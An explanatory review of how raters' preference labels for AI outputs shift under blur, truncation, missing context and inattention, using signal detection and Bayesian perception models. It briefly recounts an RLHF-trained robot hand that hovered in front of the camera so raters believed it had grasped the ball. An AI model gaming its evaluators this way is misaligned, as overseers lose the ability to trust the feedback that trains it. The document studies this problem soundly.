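# How human preference labels shift when raters see degraded or incomplete outputs

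## Preference labels and what the rater sees

A preference label records which of two outputs a person, called the rater, judged to be better. The outputs may be two chatbot answers, two translations, two pictures or two clips of a moving robot. Developers use these labels to train AI systems and to rank finished ones. But Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the reason for a preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who gave it. Part of the reason is what the rater could see, and raters often see less than they need.

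The standard example is an experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, who wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Raters watched videos of its attempts and chose the better ones. Training produced a hand that hovered between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, so the raters approved of it and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which reported the case, describes how the team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth.

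Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain the failure through the raters' beliefs. The raters rightly wanted a grasp and approved because they believed they saw one, but the training process treated their approval as approval of what the hand had actually done.

### From comparisons to a trained system

The method behind the robot hand is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the system. It credits *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) with popularizing the version in use today. The 2017 paper describes specifically what its raters did.

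Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched and compared pairs of clips, each clip lasting one to two seconds. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers left pairs that contractors could not compare out of the data. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer on average.

The second step trains a reward model on preference labels to score new outputs. Training adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict the raters' choices as well as possible. Using a reward model reduces the amount of human feedback needed. In these experiments, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. A mistake that raters make consistently in that small sample can therefore spread to behavior that no human reviews.

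In the third step, reinforcement learning changes the system so that the reward model scores its outputs higher. In the 2017 experiments, these steps ran in a loop, and raters saw new clips as the behavior improved. OpenAI used this method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which took about 900 labels and less than an hour of a rater's time, along with about 70 hours of simulated practice.

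Human judgment enters this procedure only through the comparisons, so if a rater misreads a clip and gives the wrong label, neither of the later steps can correct the error. Casper and colleagues note that the reward model learns human approval rather than actual desirability, and that optimization can exploit the difference between the two.

To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952:

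P(A over B) = σ(β(qA − qB))

Here qA and qB are the qualities of the two outputs, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. β measures how closely the rater's choices follow quality. At β = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either output, and as β grows the rater picks the better output almost every time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls β an inverse temperature, a term from physics, where high temperature means more disorder.

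Suppose A has quality 2 and B has quality 1. With β = 1, the rater prefers A with probability σ(1), or about 73%. With β = 0.2, perhaps because the clips are blurry and the rater is partly guessing, the probability drops to σ(0.2), or about 55%. But a rater with β = 1 who sees the clips perfectly would also choose A 55% of the time if the true difference in quality were only 0.2. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the quality difference, so a reward model cannot distinguish poor viewing conditions from outputs of about equal quality using the labels alone.

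The formula allows for random mistakes, such as careless clicks. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random however large the difference in quality, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Random error doesn't explain the robot hand example, where raters chose according to the quality they perceived but perceived it wrongly. Lang and colleagues replace true quality in the formula with the quality the rater believes the output has, and use this version to prove when training will favor hidden errors.

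Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous AI models and vote for one, uses the same mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model, to rank finished systems on its leaderboard. Arena's *FAQ* compares the result to the Elo ratings of chess players. *Lecture 8* of researcher Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF gives the formula in the form that language-model developers use, which replaces the two qualities with a reward model's scores for two answers to one prompt.

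### Four limits on a rater

A rater has a full view when nothing relevant to the choice is hidden or degraded, and a partial view otherwise. Lang and Forré distinguish raters who cannot see all of the behavior from raters who can see it all but lack the competence to judge it, as most people would with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Dividing these cases slightly further gives four limits on raters.

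Raters may see a complete but degraded output. Someone who compares two AI-generated videos in low resolution sees every frame of both, but may not be able to see the sixth finger or flickering shadow that would have decided their preference. Noise and heavy compression can also hide such details.

Raters may also see outputs with parts missing. When a chatbot's answer is cut off at a length limit, the rater has to decide how to judge the missing ending, and whoever runs the study has to choose a rule. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instructed raters to score the content present in a truncated summary and to treat the abrupt stop as a matter of coherence. A team that counted the missing content as an omission could easily get different labels for the same summaries.

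A complete output can still lack the evidence or context a rater needs to check it. In the robot video, raters could see the hand but not the depth. A more everyday case is a citation that the rater cannot look up. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed more than 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems with web search and found that users favored answers with more citations. In a subset of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with more votes almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.273) as citations that supported the claim (0.285). The researchers stress that this is a correlation. Hou and colleagues found the reverse preference in data from 102 researchers who did have access to the cited sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Access to the sources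 may not explain the difference, because the two groups judged different questions. Hou and colleagues also held the diversity of sources constant, so their count partly measures how often an answer cites the same source again.

Raters may also lack the time or skill to judge an output they can see in full. A rater with five minutes to review a 2,000-line program is likely to miss a security hole on line 1,400, even with all the code and documentation on screen. Casper and colleagues treat lack of time as effectively a partial view, but they consider lack of ability the deeper problem because better working conditions don't remove it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives a modest example of the effect of skill. Professional translators significantly preferred human translations to those of a strong machine system, but non-expert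 raters did not.

### Gold labels and two kinds of error

To judge a label wrong, we have to compare it with the gold label, which is the label careful judges would give if they had enough time and could see the whole output. The gold label may be easy to get for a short factual answer, but it may take days of expert work for the long program. For some AI outputs, nobody knows how to get it.

The answer chosen in a gold label is often just the better of two, and both may be incorrect, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labels also depend on taste. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts re-judge 100 votes, the experts agreed with the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is surely error, and some probably arose because the users knew what they had meant by their questions while the experts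 had to guess.

Random errors are mistakes that are independent from one rater to the next, such as clicking the wrong button or losing concentration. Because they are independent, they tend to cancel out over many labels. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured how quickly this happens for ratings of chatbot answers. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect consistency, a single rater of written answers reached 0.24, and the average of about nine raters reached 0.74.

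Raters have a shared bias when they err in the same direction. Nine people watching the robot hand from the same camera angle are likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Casper and colleagues mention a case in which raters who had to select text that satisfied certain constraints came to prefer evasive or unsubstantial examples. Perception researchers draw a related distinction between how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, or d′) and how much evidence the judge requires before saying yes (the criterion).

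### How much direct evidence exists

Few researchers have shown some raters a fixed set of AI outputs in full, shown other raters less of the same outputs, and compared the labels. Lambert writes that the effect of subtle changes in the rating interface is "not well-studied", and that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Broukhim and colleagues write that explicit comparisons of preferences across media are rare. Existing experiments have produced conflicting results on how much labels depend on what raters see.

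The effect is clearest in translation. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators whether a human or machine translation of Chinese news better expressed the meaning of the source. The translators preferred the machine in 50% of comparisons when they saw isolated sentences and in 37% when they saw whole articles. Excluding ties, they preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons, which was not a significant difference, and in 104 of 178 article comparisons, which was significant. In one article, the machine had translated an app's name in three different ways. Each version could seem acceptable in a single sentence, so a rater would have to see at least two of the sentences to notice the inconsistency. The study used only a handful of raters, though they were experienced.

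Access to a source document made much less difference in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022). Workers scored summaries from 12 systems, once without the original article and once with it, and the average scores of the systems correlated at 0.926. This may mean that the article was unnecessary, or that workers who had it still judged by general impression. A small follow-up with four workers suggests the second explanation, because a worker's score without the article predicted that same worker's score with it (a correlation of 0.404) better than other workers' scores with the article did (0.188). Both sets of scores also rose steeply with the length of the summary. The comparison is imperfect because the first question asked for a preference and the second asked how well the summary covered the article.

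*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) varied what raters knew about the person asking. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" deserves a different answer if the user has high blood pressure. Some raters saw follow-up details of this kind, while others judged the same answers without them. The added context barely changed human preferences between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o won 40% of cases without context and 41% with it, and Gemini stayed ahead. For another pair of models, the context mostly produced more ties. AI judges reacted far more strongly to the context and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini. The human ranking of those two models reversed only when the models also received the context and wrote new answers, so that reversal can't be attributed to the raters' extra information.

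Broukhim and colleagues had one group read pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts and another group hear the same words spoken. The two groups favored the same answer on 53 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Near-ties explain some of the disagreement, since agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear winners.

The translation, summary and context experiments are consistent with the idea that a partial view may matter most when it hides the difference between the two outputs, and that restoring the hidden part helps only if raters use it. But three or four experiments are weak support for a general rule, and none of them tests blur or noise.

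Evidence on those has to come from other research. Perception studies have controlled blur, noise and occlusion precisely and used tasks with known right answers, but their observers mostly judged simple patterns and photographs. Judgment research covers how people evaluate products or other people when facts are missing. Studies of AI raters test the relevant material, but usually with weaker controls, as with the citation votes above. A finding about blurred photographs applies to raters of AI-generated video only by analogy, so it deserves less weight than a direct test.

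## Sensitivity and response bias under blur, noise and inattention

A rater can miss a fault because the view is too poor to reveal it, or because the rater wants more evidence before calling something a fault. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each cause. It also explains why a rater with a poor view may report more faults than one with a clear view.

### Two overlapping bell curves

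Suppose a rater has to say whether a generated image contains a malformed hand. Signal detection theory represents what the rater sees as a single number, x, the strength of the evidence for a fault. This number varies between images, and slightly between looks at the same image because the nervous system is noisy. For clean images, x follows a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation σ. For faulty images, the curve has the same width but is centered on a higher value, μ. The curves overlap, so a middling x could come from either kind of image. The rater therefore sets a threshold, k, and answers "fault" whenever x is above it.

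The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty images that the rater reports as faulty, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean images that the rater reports as faulty. Each rate is the area under one of the curves to the right of k. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns such a proportion into a distance in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. This gives two equations:

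z(F) = −k/σ

z(H) = (μ − k)/σ

Subtracting the first from the second removes k and leaves sensitivity, the distance between the two curves measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = μ/σ

Averaging them and reversing the sign gives the criterion, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = (k − μ/2)/σ

A rater with a positive c is reluctant to say "fault", and one with a negative c says it readily. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* (Lee, Denison and Ma, 2023) calls k the absolute criterion and c the relative criterion. An experimenter can calculate c from a rater's answers, but k exists only on the rater's internal scale.

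Two hypothetical judges, Maria and Daniel, each check 100 faulty images and 100 clean ones. Maria marks 69 of the faulty images and 7 of the clean ones as faulty. Her z-scores are about 0.5 and −1.5, so her d′ is 2 and her c is 0.5. Daniel marks 93 of the faulty images and 31 of the clean ones as faulty. His z-scores are about 1.5 and −0.5, so his d′ is also 2, but his c is −0.5. Both judges get 162 of the 200 images right and are equally good at telling faulty images from clean ones, but Maria is biased toward calling images clean and Daniel toward calling them faulty.

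Counting only the faults that raters find can be misleading about who is the better judge. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticize vigilance research for this kind of mistake. People who watch for rare targets detect fewer of them as time passes, and researchers have often attributed the decline to falling sensitivity (d′). A stricter criterion (c) would produce the same decline. False alarms can distinguish the two explanations, since they should rise if sensitivity falls and drop if the criterion becomes stricter. But when false alarms start near zero, they have no room to drop, which makes the explanations hard to tell apart. Raters who check mostly good outputs for occasional errors are in a similar position. If a project doesn't record how often they flag good outputs, it can't calculate d′ or c.

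Incentives can move the criterion without changing what anyone sees. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025) describes an experiment in which observers watched a rapid stream of textures and pressed a button when they saw a square. In one condition, a miss brought an unpleasant tone and a small fine, which encouraged observers to press the button. In the other, the researchers punished false alarms instead. A rating project that rejects work for missed faults but never for false reports would probably also push its raters to report more faults.

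### Choosing between two outputs

Most preference labels come from a comparison rather than a yes-or-no question. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of such choices in 1927. In its simplest version, the rater forms an impression of each output, which equals the output's true quality plus some normally distributed noise, and picks the output with the better impression. The variances of the two noises add, so the probability of choosing A is

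P(A over B) = Φ((qA − qB)/√(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations back into a proportion.

Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit. If the noise on each output has a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 1/√2, or 0.71, standard deviations of the combined noise, and the rater picks A 76% of the time. If blur doubles the noise on one output, the gap shrinks to 1/√5 and accuracy drops to 67%. Doubling the noise on the second output as well only reduces accuracy to 64%, so most of the loss comes from degrading the first output.

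Thurstone's model gives almost the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model that reward models use, with noise corresponding to 1/β. But Thurstone's model has a separate noise term for each output. A Bradley–Terry model with a single β for all comparisons cannot represent a pair in which one video was sharp and the other was blurred.

In this model, raters never pick the better output less than 50% of the time, however large the noise becomes, so noise alone can't reverse a preference. The preference reverses only if the poor view shifts the rater's average impression. If blur doubles the noise on B and also hides a defect, so that B seems 1.5 units better than it is, the rater picks A, the better output, only 41% of the time.

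### Noise in the output and noise in the rater

The noise in these formulas has two sources. External noise is in the material, such as grain in a video or the blocks that compression leaves in a picture, and is the same for every rater who sees that copy. Internal noise arises within each rater and changes from one look to the next because attention and activity in the nervous system fluctuate.

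Internal and external noise have the same effect on a single rater's accuracy but different effects on a group's. For the pair above, one rater picks the better output 76% of the time. If all the noise is internal, it differs from rater to rater, and the majority of a large enough group will be right. If all of it is external, every rater sees the same misleading copy, and the majority is right only 76% of the time, however many people vote. If the variance is half external and half internal, the majority's accuracy can't rise above 84%. Exceeding that limit requires new copies with different noise, or a clean copy.

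Researchers can estimate the mix of internal and external noise with the double-pass method, which David Green described for hearing in 1964 and Arthur Burgess and Brian Colborne applied to vision in 1988. The observer judges the same set of items twice, with identical noise in each item both times. Only this external noise repeats, so more frequent agreement between the observer's two answers indicates that a larger share of the noise is external.

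Researchers can estimate internal noise by comparing how often an observer gives the same answer twice with how often the observer is right. If all the noise were internal, an observer who is right 76% of the time would repeat the same answer on 64% of items, because two independent answers often match by chance. With equal amounts of internal and external variance, agreement would be about 75%. If all the noise were external, agreement would be 100%, even though the observer would still be wrong on 24% of the items. Burgess and Colborne also found that internal noise grew with the noise in the image, so grain in a picture can harm judgment both directly and by making the observer less consistent.

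The method would need some care with preference labels. A rater who remembers an earlier choice will repeat it, which makes internal noise look smaller than it is. A rater with a stable quirk, such as a dislike of long answers, will also repeat choices that other raters would not make. Showing the same copies to several people would help separate such quirks from noise in the copy.

### Seeing more where one looks less

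In several experiments, people became less cautious when they saw poorly. Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2011), in *Attention induces conservative subjective biases in visual perception*, showed observers four patches of visual noise, one in each quadrant of a screen. Some patches contained a faint striped pattern called a grating. Before the patches appeared, an arrow showed which diagonal pair to attend to. The patches stayed on screen for about a third of a second, and then another arrow showed which pair to judge. It pointed to the attended pair on 70% of trials and the other pair on the rest.

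People normally detect things better where they are attending, so the researchers made the gratings fainter in the attended patches until d′ was about the same as in the unattended ones. The nine observers still reported a grating more readily in the unattended patches, with more hits and more false alarms. The difference in criterion was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

The stronger gratings in the unattended patches may have encouraged people to say yes, so Rahnev and colleagues ran another experiment with the same contrast in attended and unattended patches, at four different levels. Observers were still more willing to report a grating in the unattended patches at the two lowest levels, but the difference disappeared at the two highest. The original effect also persisted when observers received both a bonus for accurate scores and feedback after every trial. This effect is called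 subjective inflation, meaning that people report seeing more than their performance would predict.

Solovey, Graney and Lau (2014), in *A decisional account of subjective inflation of visual perception at the periphery*, found a similar bias in peripheral vision, which is less detailed than central vision even when a person tries to attend to both. Four observers each completed more than 2,000 trials. On every trial, one patch appeared where they were looking and another 12 degrees away, and then an arrow showed which to judge. The researchers adjusted the contrast so that sensitivity was about equal at both locations. The average c was about 0.65 at the center and −0.16 in the periphery. At a d′ of 2, the middle of the target range, those criteria would give 64% hits and 5% false alarms at the center, and 88% hits and 20% false alarms in the periphery.

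The sample was only four people, although each showed the pattern. In a second experiment, with 11 people, the difference in criterion disappeared when the researchers enlarged the peripheral patches. In a more recent replication, a talk listed in the program of the Vision Sciences Society's *Decision Making* (2025) session, Odegaard and colleagues reported more false alarms at unattended peripheral locations across a display 80 degrees wide. Neither telling observers about the bias beforehand nor giving them feedback on every trial removed it. Confidence, however, fell toward the edges of the display.

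Rahnev and colleagues explain the effect by proposing that attention makes the internal signal less variable, while the observer applies the same threshold, k, everywhere. Suppose k is 1.5, and in the attended patches μ is 2 and σ is 1. The observer then has 69% hits and 7% false alarms, and c is 0.5, like Maria's. Now suppose that without attention the noise doubles, so σ is 2, and the experimenter strengthens the grating so that μ is 4. Sensitivity is still 2. But because the curves are wider, more values of x exceed 1.5, including values from patches with no grating. Hits rise to 89% and false alarms to 23%, and c falls to −0.25, although the observer has not changed the threshold. This model fitted the results of all four main experiments better than a version in which attention changed only the average strength of the signal.

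### A demanding task and a blurred object

Doing another task can also make people inattentive. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, asked people to find a target letter on a screen while listening for a faint tone. The target was easy to find among small O's in the low perceptual load version, and harder to find among similar-looking letters in the high-load version. Separate groups did the two versions. Each cell in the table gives the low-load result and then the high-load result, and the last column gives c, calculated from the average rates.

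| Experiment | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tone on 17% of trials | 82% → 45% | 1.9% → 8.8% | 3.36 → 1.34 | 0.58 → 0.74 |
| 2. Tone reported before letter | 81% → 51% | 2.1% → 5.4% | 3.22 → 1.79 | 0.57 → 0.79 |
| 3. Tone on 50% of trials | 87% → 58% | 2.1% → 24% | 3.31 → 1.38 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
| 4. As in 3, no background noise | 94% → 86% | 3% → 9% | 3.69 → 2.66 | 0.16 → 0.13 |

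Sensitivity fell consistently across the experiments. In the third, listeners under high load missed 42% of the tones and reported a tone on 24% of the trials that had none. Someone who recorded only the misses would conclude that these listeners just failed to detect tones, and would overlook the false alarms.

The evidence on the criterion is weaker. Raveh and Lavie conclude that high load made listeners more lenient in the second and third experiments. They suggest that this happens when people give the tone high priority and have to pick it out of background noise. But they measured bias with a likelihood ratio, β (unrelated to the β in the Bradley–Terry model). This ratio equals e^(c × d′), so if c is positive and stays the same, the ratio falls when sensitivity falls. When c is calculated from the average rates, it shows a clear move toward "present" only in the third experiment, which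 had 14 participants. In the first two, listeners under load appear slightly more cautious. Averages can hide individual differences, so this recalculation isn't conclusive, but the load experiments support a loss of sensitivity much better than a general bias toward "present".

Blur shifted responses in the opposite direction in a study of decisions to shoot. In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) showed 38 students pictures of men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. The students had 750 milliseconds to choose "shoot" or "don't shoot". The study was mainly about racial bias, but in one experiment the researchers also blurred the object on half of the 320 trials. The effect of the blur did not depend on the man's race.

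When the object was blurred, students more often failed to shoot armed men (13% of the time instead of 9%) and slightly less often shot unarmed men (10% instead of 12%). Both changes mean fewer "shoot" responses, so in a signal detection analysis the criterion was stricter, with c rising by 0.15. Sensitivity did not clearly change, which is surprising because blur should make a gun and a phone harder to tell apart.

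Pleskac and colleagues argue that the students had not become more cautious. The standard analysis assumes that harmless objects provide no evidence of a gun, but a dark phone in an outstretched hand may look a little like one. Blur would then weaken the evidence from both objects. Suppose the evidence averages 0.5 for a phone and 2.5 for a gun, with noise of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. If blur reduces both averages by a fifth, hits drop from 84% to 69% and false alarms from 16% to 14%. The calculated c rises from 0 to 0.3 although the threshold hasn't moved.

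To test this, they used a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a limit, with separate estimates for the evidence from guns and from harmless objects. Blur clearly weakened the evidence from guns. The model showed no clear change for harmless objects, and the drop in false alarms was small, so the second half of their explanation has less support. Even so, a change in c alone isn't enough to conclude that a person has decided to be stricter, because c measures the threshold relative to the curves, and a degraded view can move the curves.

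Whether a degraded view biases raters toward yes or no may depend on how it changes the evidence. If raters keep a fixed threshold for answering yes, extra noise pushes more values above it and produces more yes answers, provided the threshold is high enough. A weaker signal leaves fewer values above the threshold and produces fewer yes answers. Inattention may act mainly by adding noise, and blur mainly by weakening the signal.

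### Is there one fixed threshold?

Lee and colleagues accept that people lean toward answering "present" when they aren't paying attention, but argue that this doesn't prove people use one fixed threshold. The experiments yield two measurements, d′ and c, while the theory has three unknowns, μ, σ and k, so many combinations of the unknowns fit the data equally well.

With sensitivity matched, the finding that c is lower without attention requires only that

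k(unattended) < [σ(unattended)/σ(attended)] × k(attended)

In the earlier example, the noise doubled and the attended threshold was 1.5, so any unattended threshold below 3 would produce the result. A fixed threshold of 1.5 meets this condition, but so does the threshold of an observer who notices the extra noise and raises it with the square root of the noise, to about 2.1. That observer's c would be 0.5 with attention and 0.06 without it, so they would still say yes more readily without attention.

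Lee and colleagues argue that to test whether people adjust their thresholds, researchers need a task in which they know what scale the observer is judging on and the best threshold changes with uncertainty. They describe an earlier experiment led by Denison that met both conditions. Observers saw a tilted pattern and decided whether it came from a category whose tilts stayed close to horizontal or from one whose tilts varied widely. When a pattern is hard to see, even a horizontal one may appear tilted, so the boundary between the categories should move outward. Observers moved it outward as their attention decreased. Other experiments that Lee and colleagues review found that people's thresholds differ, but by less than they should. In one of these, observers who knew how the experiment worked came closer to the best thresholds.

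This is good evidence that people can sometimes hold more than one threshold. It is weaker evidence about the original experiments, because Denison's patterns were easy to detect, while the gratings Rahnev and colleagues used were barely visible. Partial adjustment of the threshold could explain both sets of results. The practical problem would remain, because a rater who adjusts too little still says yes more readily when paying less attention.

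### Perception or decision?

Researchers also dispute whether people in these experiments see something in the unattended patch or only decide to say that they do. The philosopher Greyson Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, argues that the evidence doesn't show which. Supporters of subjective inflation had pointed out that the bias persists despite feedback, as a visual illusion does. Abid replies that many biases that aren't perceptual also resist feedback. For example, a superstitious person keeps knocking on wood however often someone explains that it has no effect. Abid also objects that "perceptual decision" is ambiguous. It could mean a decision that the visual system makes, or one that the person makes afterward based on the visual system's output.

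Knotts, Michel and Odegaard (2020), in *Defending subjective inflation*, concede that resistance to feedback isn't proof, but think perception is the better explanation. They doubt that anything like superstition affects judgments about faint stripes. They also cite physiological evidence that the criterion can change at an early stage of vision. In one experiment, directly altering the excitability of the primary visual cortex changed the criterion without changing sensitivity. This shows that a perceptual cause is possible, but not that it was the cause in the attention experiments.

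The debate now also covers how confident people are and whether the brain fills in missing detail. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) conclude in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* that a bias in people's beliefs about what they see can't fully explain why the edges of vision seem so detailed.

A preference label is the same whether the rater saw a flaw or only decided to report one, but the distinction matters more for the remedy. Instructions and feedback would have a good chance of correcting a lean that arose from a decision, while raters would need a better view if it arose in perception. So far, feedback and warnings have failed in the experiments that tried them, and enlarging the image has worked in one. That favors improving the view, whichever side is right about the cause.

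### What this predicts for raters looking for errors

When raters skim, a bias toward answering "present" can lower or raise an output's rating, depending on what they are asked to detect. A rater with this bias will report too many errors when asked whether an answer contains a factual error, but will give too much credit when asked whether it meets a requirement, such as including a safety warning.

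Suppose a rater with the fixed threshold from the earlier example compares two error-free outputs, reading one carefully and skimming the other. The rater reports an error in the carefully read output 7% of the time and in the skimmed output 23% of the time. If the rater prefers whichever output has no reported error and otherwise flips a coin, the carefully read output wins 58% of the time, although the two are equally good. If the rater instead checks whether each output meets a requirement, and neither does, the same rates of false reports make the skimmed output win 58% of the time. Other raters who skim the same output would share this bias.

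A direct comparison may reduce this problem. Solovey and colleagues, for instance, set the difficulty of their gratings by asking observers which of two displays contained a grating, because such choices are less open to bias than yes-or-no answers. But this benefit depends on the rater treating both outputs alike. A rater who checks each output for errors before comparing them has made two yes-or-no judgments, and the response bias in each can carry over into the preference.

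If blur weakens the evidence, the study of decisions to shoot implies the reverse. Raters would report fewer faults and fewer requirements met in a blurred image, so blur would raise its rating when they are asked about errors and lower it when they are asked about requirements. These predictions all rest on analogy, because the participants judged gratings, tones and objects in photographs rather than AI outputs. Researchers could test them by showing raters the same degraded outputs and asking half to report faults and the other half to report requirements met. A lean toward yes would lower the first group's ratings and raise the second's, whereas a general dislike of degraded outputs would lower both.

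The predictions also apply only to faults that raters know to look for. The observers in the attention experiments knew that a grating might appear. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had no such warning. The researchers recruited 25,000 people online across five experiments and gave them a task such as judging which arm of a cross was longer. On the last trial, an extra shape appeared for some of them, and the researchers then asked everyone whether they had noticed anything unusual.

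In the fifth experiment, 71% of the people who were shown a shape said yes, as did about 7% of those who were not. That gives a c of 0.45, a clear bias toward "no". Some of those who said no had seen more than they reported. In the first experiment, where the extra shape was a red line, 64% of the people who denied noticing anything still correctly said which side it was on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may hold back because they are unsure whether what they saw counts as unusual, or because they worry that noticing it will make them look inattentive to their task.

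A rater whose instructions mention malformed hands is much like the observers who were expecting a grating, and may report too many malformed hands in images they only glance at. If the same rater half-notices a shadow falling the wrong way, and the instructions do not mention shadows, the more likely error is failing to report it.

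## How people fill in the parts they cannot see

The models in the previous section treat a rater's impression as true quality plus noise. But people also know what things are usually like. Someone who sees a blurred photograph of a hand will assume the hand has five fingers. Such guesses make judgments more accurate on average, but they also pull each judgment toward what the person expected.

### Mixing evidence with expectation

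Bayesian models of perception describe how an ideal observer would combine evidence with expectation. Suppose the quality of a certain kind of output varies around an average with standard deviation σq, and the rater's impression of one output equals its true quality plus noise with standard deviation σn. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the output's quality is

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × expectation

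w = σq²/(σq² + σn²)

The evidence is the rater's impression, and the expectation is the average quality of such outputs. Each is weighted by its reliability, which is one divided by its variance. With a perfect view, the impression has no noise (σn = 0) and gets all the weight (w = 1). As the view gets worse, w falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the average. The evidence keeps more of its weight when outputs vary widely in quality, because the average then predicts any one output poorly.

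Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, used this approach to explain why faint patterns seem to move slowly. When people compare two moving gratings, the one with lower contrast consistently looks slower. The model assumes that the eye's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones, with zero as the most likely speed. For a single grating, it reduces to

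perceived speed = true speed × C²/(C² + k)

where C is the contrast and k is larger when measurements are noisier. The fraction is w, and because the expected speed is zero, the estimate is just the evidence scaled down. If k were 0.01, a grating with 40% contrast would seem to move at 94% of its true speed, and one with 10% contrast at half its true speed. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this illusion may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

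The same assumptions explain mistakes about direction. A thin rhombus moving horizontally seems to move diagonally when its contrast is low, while a fat one still seems to move horizontally. The model reproduces both results. No setting of its one free parameter predicts that people will be more accurate at low contrast than at high contrast, so the experiments could have proved it wrong.

The model fits the speed data less closely. It predicts that the illusion depends somewhat on the overall contrast of the two gratings, but people's judgments depended almost entirely on the ratio of their contrasts. Using perceived contrast instead of physical contrast improved the fit. Weiss and colleagues also had no direct evidence for the distribution of speeds they assumed. The model is good evidence that people rely on expectations when they see poorly, but weaker evidence that they do so in exactly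 the proportions the formula gives.

### How the better output can lose

Suppose a rater compares two outputs of a kind whose quality averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Output A has a true quality of 7, but it is degraded, so the noise has a standard deviation of 2. Output B has a true quality of 6 and is clear, with noise of 0.5. The weights and average estimates are

A: w = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4

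B: w = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8

On average, the rater's estimate is 0.4 higher for B, the worse output, than for A. How often the rater picks B also depends on the noise in the estimates. The weights reduce this noise to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for A and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for B, so the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. B's average lead is 0.71 standard deviations, so the rater picks B about 76% of the time. If both outputs were clear, A's average estimate would be 6.6 and the rater would pick A about 92% of the time.

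In Thurstone's model, noise alone cannot make the better output lose more than half the time. Here, the better output, A, can lose more often than that because the rater discounts the noisier impression. A rater who took both impressions at face value would still pick A 69% of the time. If many raters discount A in the same way, collecting more labels only makes it look more certain that B is better.

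Discounting still makes raters more accurate over many comparisons. If we draw the quality of both outputs at random from the distribution the rater expects, and always degrade one of them as before, a rater who uses the formula picks the better output 75% of the time, compared with 69% for a rater who takes impressions at face value. The rater who uses the formula makes fewer errors, but those errors tend to underrate good degraded outputs and overrate bad ones. For example, if A's true quality were 3 and B's were 4, A would win 76% of the time despite being worse.

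The pattern occurs only when one output is more degraded than the other. If B were as degraded as A, both estimates would shrink toward 5 by the same proportion, and A would win 64% of the time. Blurring B would therefore improve the labels for this pair, even though it removes information. It would be a bad general policy, however, because it would reduce accuracy over all pairs from 75% to 65%. Still, showing one video in high resolution and the other in low resolution creates a bias that showing both in low resolution would avoid.

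The example assumes the rater's expectation is correct. A rater who thought such outputs averaged 4 would pick B 96% of the time, and one who thought they averaged 7 would pick A 92% of the time. A low opinion of AI systems would therefore bias labels most against good outputs that are hard to see. The rater also has to know how poor the view is, but in the experiments Lee and colleagues reviewed, people often adjusted too little for uncertainty.

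### Faces with parts missing

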